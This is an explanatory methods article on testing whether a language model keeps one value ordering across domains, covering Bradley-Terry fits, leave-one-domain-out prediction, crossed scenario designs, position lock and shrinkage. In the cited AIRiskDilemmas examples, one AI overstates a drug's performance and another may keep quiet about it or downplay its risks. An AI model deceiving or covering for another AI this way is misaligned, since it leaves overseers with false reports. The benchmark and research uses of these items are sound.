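# Testing whether a language model has one value ordering across domains: leave-one-domain-out prediction and variance decomposition

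## What it means to say that a model has one value ordering

Large language models regularly handle requests in which two values conflict. Telling the truth may hurt someone, and protecting someone may mean overriding that person's wishes. Researchers study such conflicts by writing many of them, recording which option a model picks, and summarising the picks as a ranking, such as honesty above care above autonomy. A ranking is appealing partly because it seems to predict how the model will handle conflicts it hasn't been tested on. Two statistical tests, leave-one-domain-out prediction and variance decomposition, help check whether a ranking found in one area of life holds in another.

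Honesty can conflict with care in a hospital, at work or in a family, and a model must then choose between a truthful answer and one that spares the person distress. The night before her surgery, a patient asks a hospital's chatbot whether her latest scan showed anything new. It did, and the news will keep her awake that night. An employee just back from sick leave asks whether his presentation went well, but it went badly. A grandmother asks whether her grandson wears the sweater she knitted, but he gave it away.

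Suppose the model chooses to tell the truth to both the patient and the employee. If it has one value ordering, with honesty at the top, it will probably also tell the grandmother the truth about the sweater. If it orders values differently in family matters, its first two choices would not reliably predict the third.

### Scenarios, domains and utilities

A value conflict scenario describes a situation with two options, each of which serves a different value. The conflict matters because a model can otherwise endorse honesty without giving up another value. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses the same reasoning, that priorities become observable once a setting forces a trade-off. In a scenario from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring AI discovers that a second AI has overstated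 the performance of an experimental medication. Reporting this serves truthfulness, while keeping quiet serves collaboration and also protects terminally ill children who will die without the drug.

That example does not fully fit the definition, because the quiet option serves two values. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of everyday dilemmas, also assigns each option a single dominant value and calls this a simplification. The values also overlap. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) defines honesty as being truthful, calibrated and open about uncertainty, and autonomy as preserving the user's agency and informed choice. But an informed choice needs true information, so some honest answers also serve autonomy. The invented example here uses these two definitions and adds care, meaning concern for the well-being of the people affected.

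A domain is a class of scenarios that share a subject; medicine, work and family are the domains in the example. Researchers define the domains before they see the results, because someone who sorts scenarios after reading the answers can always find groups within which a model looks consistent.

Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, and two scenarios that set honesty against care will differ in many details besides. A random-utility model makes room for this. Each option has a fixed utility plus some random noise, and the model chooses the option with the higher total. The fixed part is the value utility, a number for a value's strength, such that the difference between two of these numbers gives the log-odds of choosing one value over the other. When the difference in noise follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, which carries the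 names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. For values a and b with utilities u(a) and u(b):

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

If honesty has a utility of 0.8, care 0.2 and autonomy −1.0, the gap between honesty and care is 0.6, so the model chooses honesty over care with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 0.65. The gap between honesty and autonomy is 1.8, so it chooses honesty over autonomy about 86% of the time. Adding 5 to all three utilities changes no probability, because only the gaps matter, so by convention the utilities sum to zero. The formula fits absolute values badly, because a model that never lied to spare anyone's feelings would need an infinite gap between honesty and care.

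### Three strengths of the claim, and two rivals

The expectation that one ordering should hold everywhere comes from the study of people. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) summarises psychologists' findings that values influence a person's behaviour across time and contexts. The corresponding claim for a language model is that it has a global ordering, meaning that one ranking of values, or one set of value utilities, governs its choices in every domain. Having one ranking and having one set of utilities are different claims, and there is a third claim between them.

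In its weakest form, the claim is that a model ranks values in the same order in every domain. For example, it might choose honesty over care more than half the time in medicine, at work and in the family, though the exact rate can vary freely between domains. Its choices in medicine and at work would then predict which value it usually chooses in the family, but not how often it does so.

A stronger version holds that the utilities are the same up to a domain-specific scale. Write u_d(v) for the utility of value v in domain d. Then

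u_d(v) = s_d × u(v), with s_d greater than zero.

All the gaps between values in a domain now stretch or shrink by the same factor. If the gap between honesty and care is half as wide in the family as at work, so is the gap between care and autonomy. One well-measured family gap is therefore enough to calculate the others from the work gaps. But the scale may not reflect anything about values. Noisier choices also shrink every gap by the same factor, so confusingly written family scenarios would have the same effect as weaker priorities.

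The strongest version sets every s_d to 1. Utilities are then identical across domains, so a forecast for the family needs no data from that family.

One rival to these claims is a shared core with domain deviations:

u_d(v) = u(v) + δ_d(v)

Here δ_d(v) is the domain-by-value interaction, the difference between a value's utility in domain d and its global utility. *Growth First, Care Second?* reports a pattern of this kind. All three models it studied consistently put Benevolence & Connection last, but they gave more weight to Security & Stability in advice focused on women and to Exploration & Growth in career questions. One can write any set of utilities as a core plus deviations, so this position has content only once someone specifies how large the deviations are.

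The other rival is that the orderings are unrelated, in which case medicine and work give no information about the family. (A model might also draw on a mixture of orderings within a single domain, which is a separate possibility.)

The table illustrates all five positions with invented numbers. Each cell lists the utilities of honesty, care and autonomy, in that order, followed by how often honesty beats care.

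| Position | Medicine | Work | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical utilities | 0.8, 0.2, −1.0: 65% | 0.8, 0.2, −1.0: 65% | 0.8, 0.2, −1.0: 65% |
| Same up to scale | 1.6, 0.4, −2.0: 77% | 0.8, 0.2, −1.0: 65% | 0.4, 0.1, −0.5: 57% |
| Same order only | 0.8, 0.2, −1.0: 65% | 1.0, −0.4, −0.6: 80% | 0.6, 0.5, −1.1: 52% |
| Shared core with deviations | 1.0, −0.1, −0.9: 75% | 1.1, 0.0, −1.1: 75% | 0.3, 0.7, −1.0: 40% |
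| Unrelated orderings | 0.8, 0.2, −1.0: 65% | −0.9, −0.1, 1.0: 31% | −0.3, 1.1, −0.8: 20% |

### Why a ranking by itself is no evidence

Any method that gives each value a number produces a ranking (ties aside), so a ranking computed from pooled choices does not by itself show that a model has one value ordering across domains. Chiu and colleagues pooled each model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas set in healthcare, education and other contexts, and computed an Elo rating, the kind of score chess players have, for each of 16 values. The same calculation would have produced 16 ratings even if the model had followed a different ordering in every context. Their separate check of how well the contexts agree is therefore more relevant here than the ranking.

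The unrelated orderings in the table show how misleading a pooled ranking can be. Suppose each pair of values comes up equally often in each domain. Averaged over the three domains, care beats honesty 62% of the time, honesty beats autonomy 54%, and care beats autonomy 63%, so the pooled ranking puts care first, honesty second and autonomy last. This matches the ordering in the family domain, but in medicine honesty comes first, and at work autonomy comes first and honesty last.

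In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short descriptions, each of a violation of one of seven moral principles, and asked which violation was worse. Each model made twelve sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of the descriptions. The researchers then checked each set for transitivity, which any ranking requires. If violating honesty is worse than violating care, and violating care is worse than violating autonomy, then violating honesty must be worse than violating autonomy.

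Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted some single ranking under the loosest standard, where a choice has to agree with the ranking at least half the time. When Wasson and colleagues required agreement at least 90% of the time, 8 sets fitted one. They then averaged each model's twelve sets. Four of the five models produced a clean ranking, all with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For three of those four, the pooled ranking matched none of the twelve sets averaged to produce it, which the researchers call an aggregation artifact.

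Llama 4, the fifth model, stayed intransitive even after pooling, so averaging does not guarantee that the majority choices are transitive. One could still rank its principles by counting wins, and the result would look no different from the other models' rankings. The twelve sets differed in severity and presentation order, not in subject matter. The study therefore shows the effect of pooling across severity and presentation order, but not whether models order values differently in medicine and in the family.

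### The best-known claim of a single value system

A ranking has some support when it predicts choices that were not used to compute it. In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known attempt to show this for language models, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) conclude that coherent value systems emerge in these models and become more coherent as the models grow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers, which is a random-utility model with Gaussian rather than logistic noise, and gave each outcome its own mean utility and variance.

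In the version published at NeurIPS, Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and used 8,965 pairs to fit the 1,000 parameters. They then tested the fitted utilities on randomly sampled pairs that they had held out. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of cases. Utilities fitted to the answers of an imaginary model that flips a coin predicted 50.3%. The coin-flip answers also produced a full ranking of the 500 outcomes, but its near-chance accuracy on held-out pairs showed that the ranking reflected no real preferences.

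This is much better evidence than a pooled ranking. GPT-4o's choices among those outcomes have an order that noise does not explain. But the researchers held out only pairs, and the outcomes in those pairs had already appeared in other pairs during the fit. They did not hold out a whole subject area and predict it from a fit to the rest.

They also could not have done so with these utilities alone, because each utility belongs to an outcome, not to a value. An outcome that appears in no fitted pair has no utility from which to predict preferences. The utilities can also fit very well when the model's value ordering depends on the domain. For example, a model might strongly prefer "a doctor tells a patient the truth" to "a doctor comforts a patient with a lie", but have the opposite preference about grandsons and grandmothers. Four separate utilities describe those preferences perfectly, even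 though the model ranks honesty above care in one domain and below it in the other. An accuracy of 92% on held-out pairs is therefore compatible with every row of the table above.

The robustness checks leave the same gap because they keep the outcomes fixed and change only how the question is presented. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the prompt, relabelled the options, and put software-engineering logs before the question. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim even for fixed outcomes, reporting larger shifts when the question is part of a task such as writing a news article.

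Earlier work on consistency also doesn't show whether a model has one value ordering across domains. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, measured whether a model's answers agree across paraphrases, translations, question formats and related questions on one topic. They found larger models fairly consistent by these measures. But a model could give matching answers to every question about euthanasia and still weigh honesty against care differently in a hospital and in an office.

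### Two tests that use domains

In leave-one-domain-out prediction, researchers fit value utilities on all domains but one, check how well these predict choices in the domain left out, and repeat this for every domain. This measures how far one can trust a forecast for a domain not used in the fit. In a variance decomposition, researchers estimate how much of the variation in choices comes from global utilities and how much from domain-by-value interactions. This measures how large the departures from the global utilities are on average, though departures that are small on average can still reverse a particular choice.

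The shared core in the table shows that a large global part does not guarantee accurate predictions in a new domain. The global part accounts for about 87% of the variation across the nine utilities, measured in squared utilities. But utilities fitted on medicine and work would put honesty ahead of care in 75% of family conflicts, when the true figure is 40%.

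## Choosing domains and building the scenario set

When the forecast for the family domain is 75% and the true figure is 40%, the model may order values differently in that domain, or the family scenarios may be shorter, less serious or about different values than those used in the fit. Researchers have to remove such differences between scenarios before testing the model, because no later calculation can fully separate their effects from that of the domain.

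### What counts as a domain

A researcher first needs a written rule that assigns any scenario to one domain from its text alone. For example, a scenario in which a nurse wonders whether to tell a colleague that he smells of alcohol could fall under medicine or work. A rule based on the relationship between the people involved puts it under work, because the two are colleagues. Two people can then sort a sample of scenarios by the rule, without seeing any of the model's choices, and rewrite the rule where they disagree.

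Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, derived their domains from the texts. They had GPT-4 write more than 50,000 everyday dilemmas, used topic modelling (a statistical method that groups texts by theme) to find 17 topics, and sampled 80 dilemmas from each. No tested model's choices influenced the grouping, but several topics overlap, such as family and the topic covering pregnancy, children and marriage. The sample dilemma for family, in which a single mother must choose between her two jobs and further education, would fit just as well under careers. Leaving out family while keeping the overlapping topic in the fit makes the test easy. Merging such topics makes the test harder and its result easier to interpret, but having fewer domains also makes the result less certain.

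Researchers also use "domain" or "context" to mean the writing task (what the user wants the model to produce), the persona or the source dataset. A model may weigh honesty against care differently in a news article than in a direct answer, but within each task weigh them the same way in medical and family scenarios.

A persona is a character whose point of view the model has to take. In *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), the model judges whether an action would be acceptable to "Character A", whose values the prompt describes, so its answer depends on the character. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) compares personas against a neutral preamble rather than no preamble, because even a preamble unrelated to values can shift choices.

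The source dataset is the easiest of these to mistake for subject matter. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 5,144 situations from four datasets to 35 model configurations. They accepted a result as general only if, among other conditions, it kept its sign whichever dataset they left out. This is much like leave-one-domain-out prediction, except that the datasets also differ in length and format. One has 104 long social situations with five possible responses each, and another has 680 short ones with two. If a result changed between them, length or format could be the reason. A test of domains should use the same task, format and method of writing throughout, and no persona.

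### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every pair of values occurs in every domain. Honesty, care and autonomy form three pairs, so three domains give nine cells. With 20 scenarios in each cell there are 180 scenarios. If the model sees each one in both option orders and answers five times per order, it gives 1,800 answers. For k values, D domains, n scenarios per cell and r answers per order, the total is

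k(k − 1)/2 × D × n × 2 × r

A small set of values is usually the better choice, because the number of value pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of values. AIRiskDilemmas, the dataset Chiu and colleagues built to study 16 values, covers nine domains. Crossing all 120 pairs of those values with the nine domains gives 1,080 cells, so the dataset's 3,000 dilemmas would average fewer than three per cell.

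Adding scenarios also helps more than repeating the same ones. Suppose the model chooses honesty over care half the time on average, but its rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 200 answers per cell, the standard error of the average is about 9.5 points for 5 scenarios asked 40 times each, 5.5 points for 20 scenarios asked 10 times each, and 3.8 points for 100 scenarios asked twice each.

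Repeating the same scenario adds almost no information at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in the model's output. Chiu and colleagues ran GPT-4-turbo five times on 100 of the everyday dilemmas, and the number of times it chose the first action had a standard deviation of about one across runs. At that setting, nearly all the variation in a cell comes from differences between scenarios.

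### When a pair occurs in one domain only

Suppose a researcher tests each value pair in only one domain: honesty against care in medicine, care against autonomy at work, and honesty against autonomy in the family. The model chooses the first value of each pair in 65%, 77% and 86% of cases, respectively. The utilities from the earlier example (0.8 for honesty, 0.2 for care and −1.0 for autonomy) reproduce all three figures, so the data look like good evidence for a global ordering.

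A model with a different ordering in each domain could give the same three figures. Each untested cell in the grid below shows the rate under the global ordering, followed by the rate under this alternative.

| Conflict | Medicine | Work | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over care | 65% (tested) | 65% or 12% | 65% or 43% |
| Care over autonomy | 77% or 18% | 77% (tested) | 77% or 89% |
| Honesty over autonomy | 86% or 29% | 86% or 32% | 86% (tested) |

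Under the alternative, the model puts autonomy first in medicine and care first at work and in the family. The results from the tested cells are consistent with this, and adding more scenarios to those cells would not help rule it out.

Leave-one-domain-out prediction doesn't solve the problem either. The researcher can forecast from medicine and work that honesty will beat autonomy in 86% of family conflicts, since the gaps of 0.6 and 1.2 add up to 1.8. If the true rate were 40%, the model might order values differently in the family domain, or the utilities might miss something about honesty against autonomy in every domain. The researcher cannot separate these effects because the pair and the domain changed together.

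### The Reddit posts as a real case

Real dilemmas rarely form a crossed design, in which every value conflict appears in every domain. *Growth First, Care Second?* used 5,728 posts from four Reddit advice forums: 3,095 from r/AskWomenAdvice, 1,760 from r/CareerAdvice, 484 from r/FriendshipAdvice and 389 from r/AskMenAdvice. GPT-4o named the value behind each option, and the researchers counted how often each pair of values conflicted in a post. The five most frequent conflicts in three of the forums are listed below.

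| Rank | Career | Friendship | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stability, growth | Security, connection | Security, respect |
| 2 | Security, self-actualization | Security, respect | Security, connection |
| 3 | Stability, self-actualization | Security, commitment | Security, growth |
| 4 | Stability, advancement | Harmony, security | Security, commitment |
| 5 | Security, growth | Harmony, respect | Security, self-actualization |

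The published table ranks the pairs but doesn't give counts, so the top pair may not account for most of a forum's posts. Still, the career and friendship lists share no pair, and security is the only value on both. If a model favoured growth in career posts and neglected connection in friendship posts, we couldn't tell from these conflicts whether the subject or the pair of values was responsible.

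To study the models' choices, the researchers merged the values into four broad categories, including Security & Stability, and gave a category's three opponents equal weight when averaging its win rates. Merging fills more cells, and the equal weights stop a frequent pair from dominating the average. But some of the confounding between values and domains remains within the category, because Security & Stability may mean mainly stability in career posts and security in friendship posts.

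### A connected comparison graph

One can draw the scenario set as a graph, with a dot for each value and a line between any two values that conflict in at least one scenario. The fit can compare two values only if a path of lines connects them. If the graph has two separate parts, adding 5 to every utility in one part changes no predicted choice in any scenario, so the data can't determine how utilities in one part compare with those in the other.

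If utilities are fitted on the career posts alone, using only the conflicts in the table, then connection, respect, commitment and harmony get no utility. Each of the five friendship conflicts involves at least one of these values, so the fit can't forecast any of those conflicts. Adding the men's posts only partly fixes this. Their list shares two pairs with the career list and three with the friendship list, so security now connects growth to connection, and the fit can forecast those three friendship conflicts. The other two involve harmony, which is on neither the career list nor the men's, so it still has no utility. Even for those three, the link depends entirely on the smallest of the four forums, and a utility gap calculated from two other gaps carries the errors of both.

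For leave-one-domain-out prediction, the graph must stay connected when any one domain is removed, and must still include every value that the removed domain uses. The own-domain fit, which serves as the ceiling, also needs a connected graph within each domain. A crossed design meets both conditions if the model answers enough of the scenarios in every cell.

### Checking the value labels

A scenario belongs in the cell for honesty and care only if one option serves honesty and the other serves care. In most scenario sets, a language model supplies the labels and people check a sample. For the Reddit posts, two of the researchers read 800 of GPT-4o's labels along with its reasons and accepted 92%. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that reaches 1 when raters always agree, was 0.83. For 150 dilemmas in AIRiskDilemmas, Chiu and colleagues asked two people per dilemma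 to rate how strongly each label supported its action. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5, with a weighted kappa of 0.61.

In both checks the raters saw the proposed label first. People may accept a plausible label even when another would fit just as well. In a stricter check, raters would choose a label from the full list without seeing the proposed one.

Raters should also look for values that appear on both sides of a scenario. In one AIRiskDilemmas scenario, an AI can downplay another AI's risks to keep a healthcare service running, or report them accurately. Downplaying is labeled with care and protection, and accurate reporting with protection, professionalism and truthfulness. The model's choice is no evidence of how it ranks protection, and it isn't a clean comparison of truthfulness with care either.

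Labelling errors that differ between domains distort the results most. If the labelling model files kindness to a patient under care but kindness to a colleague under professionalism, care will seem to differ in strength between medicine and work. The researcher should therefore report label accuracy for each domain as well as overall.

### Stakes, rules and near-duplicates

Medical scenarios tend to involve life and death, while family scenarios tend to involve hurt feelings. A model that becomes more truthful as the stakes rise would then seem to have a separate value ordering for medicine. Combining existing datasets can widen this difference in stakes. Lee and colleagues collected 345 long dilemmas with consequences such as loss of life or large financial losses, deliberately departing from everyday sets like DailyDilemmas. They also found that simplifying their dilemmas changed the models'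 performance, so the amount of detail needs to match across domains too. Before testing any model, researchers can have raters score the stakes of every scenario, then balance the set so that each domain has the same spread of scores.

Rules create a similar problem. Won and colleagues kept only dilemmas in which no law, safety rule or contract forces one of the options. Such rules are more common in medicine and at work than in families. The dilemma in which a patient asks about her scan the night before surgery may fail this test, because the new finding could bear on her consent to the operation. A dilemma in which a patient asks whether her snoring kept the ward awake also sets honesty against care, but no consent rule settles the answer, and the stakes are closer to those of the grandmother's sweater.

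Near-duplicates make a scenario set look larger than it is. To build AIRiskDilemmas, Chiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ten dilemmas from each of 1,040 short questions, then randomly sampled 3,000 of the results. A dilemma in the final set has roughly a 95% chance of sharing its source question with at least one other. If one of the two is used to fit the utilities and the other to score them, the score will be too high.

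But shared seeds can also be useful. Hurt pride over a presentation and hurt pride over a sweater are nearly the same conflict in two domains, and writing each seed once for every domain gives a cleaner comparison between them. Such a set tests whether an ordering holds for the same conflicts in a new domain, which is an easier test than whether it holds for new conflicts. The researcher should then count seeds instead of scenarios when calculating uncertainty, and keep scenarios from one seed together when splitting the data within a domain.

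### Refusals and position bias

Models sometimes refuse to choose, and probably not at random. Mixtral-8x7B answered only 74.85% of DailyDilemmas, even after Chiu and colleagues told it that it had to pick an action. They suspect that it avoided dilemmas about purity in particular. Counting a refusal as half a vote for each side would treat it as indifference without evidence, and dropping refusals without reporting them would hide which conflicts are missing. Chetvergov and colleagues treat unreadable answers as missing and make a claim only if at least 80% of the answers in every dataset are valid. The same threshold makes sense for each domain, and preferably for each cell. The model also has less reason to refuse when the decision clearly belongs to the person or system choosing in the scenario.

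Many models lean towards the first or the second option regardless of its content. Chetvergov and colleagues found this bias in all 18 configurations that met the conditions for this check. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight towards the second, by up to 16 percentage points. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or showing each scenario in both orders and averaging the choices.

The standard AIRiskDilemmas prompt always lists acting first and refraining second, so a tendency to choose the first option looks the same as a tendency to choose action. Swapping the options separates the two. The researcher should also vary which value requires action, or a model that tends to choose inaction will seem to rank whichever value usually requires action too low.

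Averaging over both orders can still mislead. If a model answers "B" to a scenario every time, whatever B stands for, it picks honesty in one order and care in the other, and the average is exactly 50%. Won and colleagues call this position lock. On one of their 18 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same letter in all 20 answers under each order, so its average was indistinguishable from that of a model that weighs both values equally.

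Locked scenarios are worse than random noise for the two tests of a global ordering, because they may be more common in one domain. Suppose the model chooses honesty over care 75% of the time wherever it responds to the content, but is locked on 40% of the family scenarios. Its overall rate in the family domain is then 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50%, or 65%. The utility gap between honesty and care falls from about 1.1 to 0.6, so the model seems to have weaker priorities in that domain.

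The remedy is to compare the most frequent letter under the two orders for every scenario. If the letter stays the same, the model may be locked onto it. Some matches will be due to chance, and in this study an indifferent model would look locked on about a third of the dilemmas. Opus 4.8 looked locked on 61% through a command-line client, 39% through the provider's API, and 22% with reasoning switched on. The access method and reasoning settings should therefore be the same in every domain.

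### Existing scenario sets

None of the fixed datasets has a crossed design, but ConflictScope can help build one. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) introduces this pipeline, which generates scenarios for pairs of values from a set the researcher defines. It also writes a user message for each scenario and evaluates the model's free-text reply. Models gave more weight to personal values such as autonomy, and less to protective ones such as harmlessness, in open-ended replies than in multiple-choice answers. Mixing the two formats across domains would therefore create false differences between domains.

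| Source | Size | Values | Domains | Use in a crossed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDilemmas | 1,360 dilemmas | 301, often several per option | 17 topics, 80 dilemmas each | Balanced by topic but not by pair; values and topics need merging |
| AIRiskDilemmas | 3,000 dilemmas | 16, often several per option | 9 | Manageable list of values; an AI always decides; many shared seeds |
| ConflictScope | Depends on the run | Chosen by the user | Best specified before generation | Can target missing pairs; labels, stakes and duplicates need checking |
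| Reddit posts | 5,728 posts | 2,288, merged into 4; one per option | 4 forums | Real conflicts; pairs vary with the forum |

The most practical plan is to generate the crossed set and use real posts to check that it resembles what people ask. Generated dilemmas can differ from real ones. Chiu and colleagues compared each of 30 Reddit posts with the three most similar dilemmas in their own dataset and judged only about half of the 90 pairs to be similar.

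### Checklist

1. Write the rule for assigning domains, and apply it before any model answers.
2. Use the same task, format, access route and reasoning settings in every domain, and no persona.
3. Limit the values so that every pair can have about 20 scenarios in every domain.
4. Remove each domain in turn and confirm that the remaining pairs still connect all the values.
5. Have raters label a sample without seeing the proposed labels, and compare accuracy across domains.
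6. Match the domains on stakes, length and detail, and drop scenarios that a rule already decides.
7. Write each seed for every domain or for only one, and never split a seed between fitting and scoring within a domain.
8. Show both option orders, and vary which value requires action.
9. Report the share of valid answers and the share of locked scenarios in every cell before fitting any utilities.

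## Fitting a value ordering to a model's choices

The crossed design, with three values and three domains, gives 1,800 answers. Fitting an ordering reduces them to three utilities. The fit uses logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome depend on several inputs. Here the outcome is whether the model chose the option listed first, and the main inputs are the values the two options serve.

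### Coding the choices

For each answer, the researcher writes a row with 1 under the value of the first option, −1 under the value of the second and 0 under any other value. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as logistic regression on these contrasts. Two more columns account for position and wording. The rows form the design matrix, and the last column below holds the outcome.

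| Scenario | Honesty | Care | Autonomy | Position | Wording | Chose first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's scan, truth first | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patient's scan, reassurance first | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Employee begs for good news about his presentation, truth first | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Overworked employee wants to keep a project, taking him off it first | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

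If the first option serves value a and the second serves value b, then

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b) + p + w × z)))

The position term p measures how much the model favors an option for being presented first. At p = 0.4, a model that weighs two values equally still picks the first option 60% of the time. Fang and colleagues note that sports statisticians use the same kind of term for home advantage.

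The position term p is useful even when the model sees every scenario in both orders. Suppose the true gap between two values is 1.8 and p is 1. The model chooses the stronger value 94% of the time when it comes first and 69% when it comes second. The average is 82%, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.5. If the model leans towards the first option more in one domain than in another, the researcher should estimate p separately for each domain. Otherwise, the model's priorities will seem weaker in the domain where it leans more.

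The wording entry z is 1 if the text favours the first option, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it is neutral, and w is the strength of the effect. Tim, a researcher who posted an interim analysis on the forum LessWrong, included such a term when ranking 3,302 values from 43,960 questions. The questions come from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), and many were written to favour one value. In one, a volunteer on a cold case asks how the police recover deleted files. The question sets legal justice against experience sharing, and the urgency of the case favours legal justice. Without the wording term, a value would rise in the ranking just because more questions favoured it.

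Someone has to code which value each scenario's wording favours before seeing the answers, and the wording in each domain should favour each value about equally often. If only the family scenarios have slanted wording, and it always favours care, the researcher can't separate the effect of the wording from a stronger preference for care in family scenarios.

### Fixing the zero point

The researcher could set one utility to zero instead of making the utilities sum to zero. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses the sum-to-zero constraint, and Fang and colleagues cite a result that this constraint minimises the variance of the estimates.

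Making the scores sum to zero is also better for comparing domains. If honesty is instead fixed at zero in every domain, it appears perfectly stable, and all the differences between domains show up in the scores for care and autonomy. The predicted choices would be the same, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion about which values depend on the domain.

### Maximising the likelihood

The likelihood is the probability that a given set of utilities assigns to all the answers together. Researchers work with its logarithm, which turns a product over answers into a sum. With y equal to 1 if the model chose the first option and 0 otherwise,

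ℓ = Σ [y × log P + (1 − y) × log(1 − P)]

A computer adjusts the utilities, along with p and w, until ℓ stops rising. The log loss is −ℓ divided by the number of answers, so the best fit also has the lowest log loss on the data used to fit it.

Suppose a model gives 200 answers for each pair of values in medicine, with no position or wording effects. It chooses honesty over care 129 times, honesty over autonomy 172 times and care over autonomy 154 times. Honesty then has 301 wins, care 225 and autonomy 74. The maximum-likelihood utilities make each value's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Utilities of 0.8, 0.2 and −1.0 give expected totals of 300.8, 224.6 and 74.7, so the maximum-likelihood utilities are within 0.01 of these.

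The formula for ℓ assumes independent answers, an assumption that *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes as typical when fitting this model. Five answers to the same scenario aren't independent. In a balanced design, this dependence has little effect on the utilities, but it makes the usual standard errors too small.

### The invented example

The medical counts above come from an invented model whose utilities differ between domains. The last three columns show how often it chooses the first value named.

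| Domain | Honesty | Care | Autonomy | Honesty over care | Honesty over autonomy | Care over autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 65% | 86% | 77% |
| Work | 1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 86% | 86% | 50% |
| Family | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Average utilities | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 65% | 77% | 65% |

In the family domain, the gap between honesty and care is −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6, so the model chooses honesty over care with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.6)), or 35%. Care ranks first in this domain, and honesty and autonomy are tied.

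The average ranking is honesty, then care, then autonomy. It matches the model's ranking in medicine exactly and has the same top value as its ranking at work. But the averages predict that the model will tell the grandmother the truth about her sweater in about 65% of such conflicts, and it does so in 35%. An ordering fitted on medicine and work alone would predict the family choices worse than chance.

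A fit to the pooled choices also hides the family domain. It gives utilities of 0.51, 0.03 and −0.54, compared with averages of 0.6, 0 and −0.6. The ranking is the same, but the gaps are narrower because percentages flatten out near 100%, so the wide gaps in the work domain raise the pooled percentages less than they raise the average utilities.

### Unanimous choices and shrinkage

Suppose a model chooses honesty over care in all 20 of its answers. A gap of 2 gives a log-likelihood of −2.54, a gap of 4 gives −0.36, and a gap of 8 gives −0.007. A larger gap always fits better, so the best estimate is infinite. The software will either report an error or stop at a large number that depends on its settings. An infinite gap predicts that the model will never choose care, so a single choice of care in a new domain would make the log loss infinite.

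Fang and colleagues state the general condition for finite utilities, which Ford proved in 1957. For every way of dividing the values into two groups, the model must choose a value from each group over a value from the other at least once. If the model always chooses honesty over care, but sometimes chooses autonomy over honesty and care over autonomy, all three utilities are finite. If it never chooses care or autonomy over honesty, honesty's utility is infinite.

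Shrinkage solves this problem by penalising large utilities. In its most common form, known as ridge regression, the researcher maximises

ℓ − (λ/2) × Σ u(v)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the 20 unanimous answers, λ = 0.1 gives a gap of about 4.5, or a 99% chance of choosing honesty. With λ = 1 the gap is 2.65 (93%), and with λ = 10 it is about 1 (74%). More evidence weakens the effect of the penalty: 200 unanimous answers with λ = 1 give the same gap of 4.5 as 20 answers with λ = 0.1. The penalty amounts to assuming, before seeing the data, that the utilities follow a normal distribution around zero with variance 1/λ. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use a normal prior of this kind, with utilities that sum to zero.

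The researcher can choose λ by testing which strength best predicts held-out scenarios from the domains used in the fit. The domain left out for the final test must not influence this choice. Domains should also contribute equal numbers of scenarios, because the same λ pulls utilities harder towards zero where there are fewer answers. Otherwise, the model's priorities would seem weaker in a family domain with a quarter as many scenarios as the others.

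Shrinkage matters most when there are many values and few comparisons. In Tim's fit, each value appears in about 27 questions on average. For Grok-4, the gap between "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" is 7.10, which implies that it would choose the first about 99.9% of the time. With so few questions, we can tell that the preference is strong, but we can't distinguish 99% from 99.9%. GPT-4.1-mini's gap for the same pair is 1.73, which implies 85%, and we can estimate that more reliably from a sample this small.

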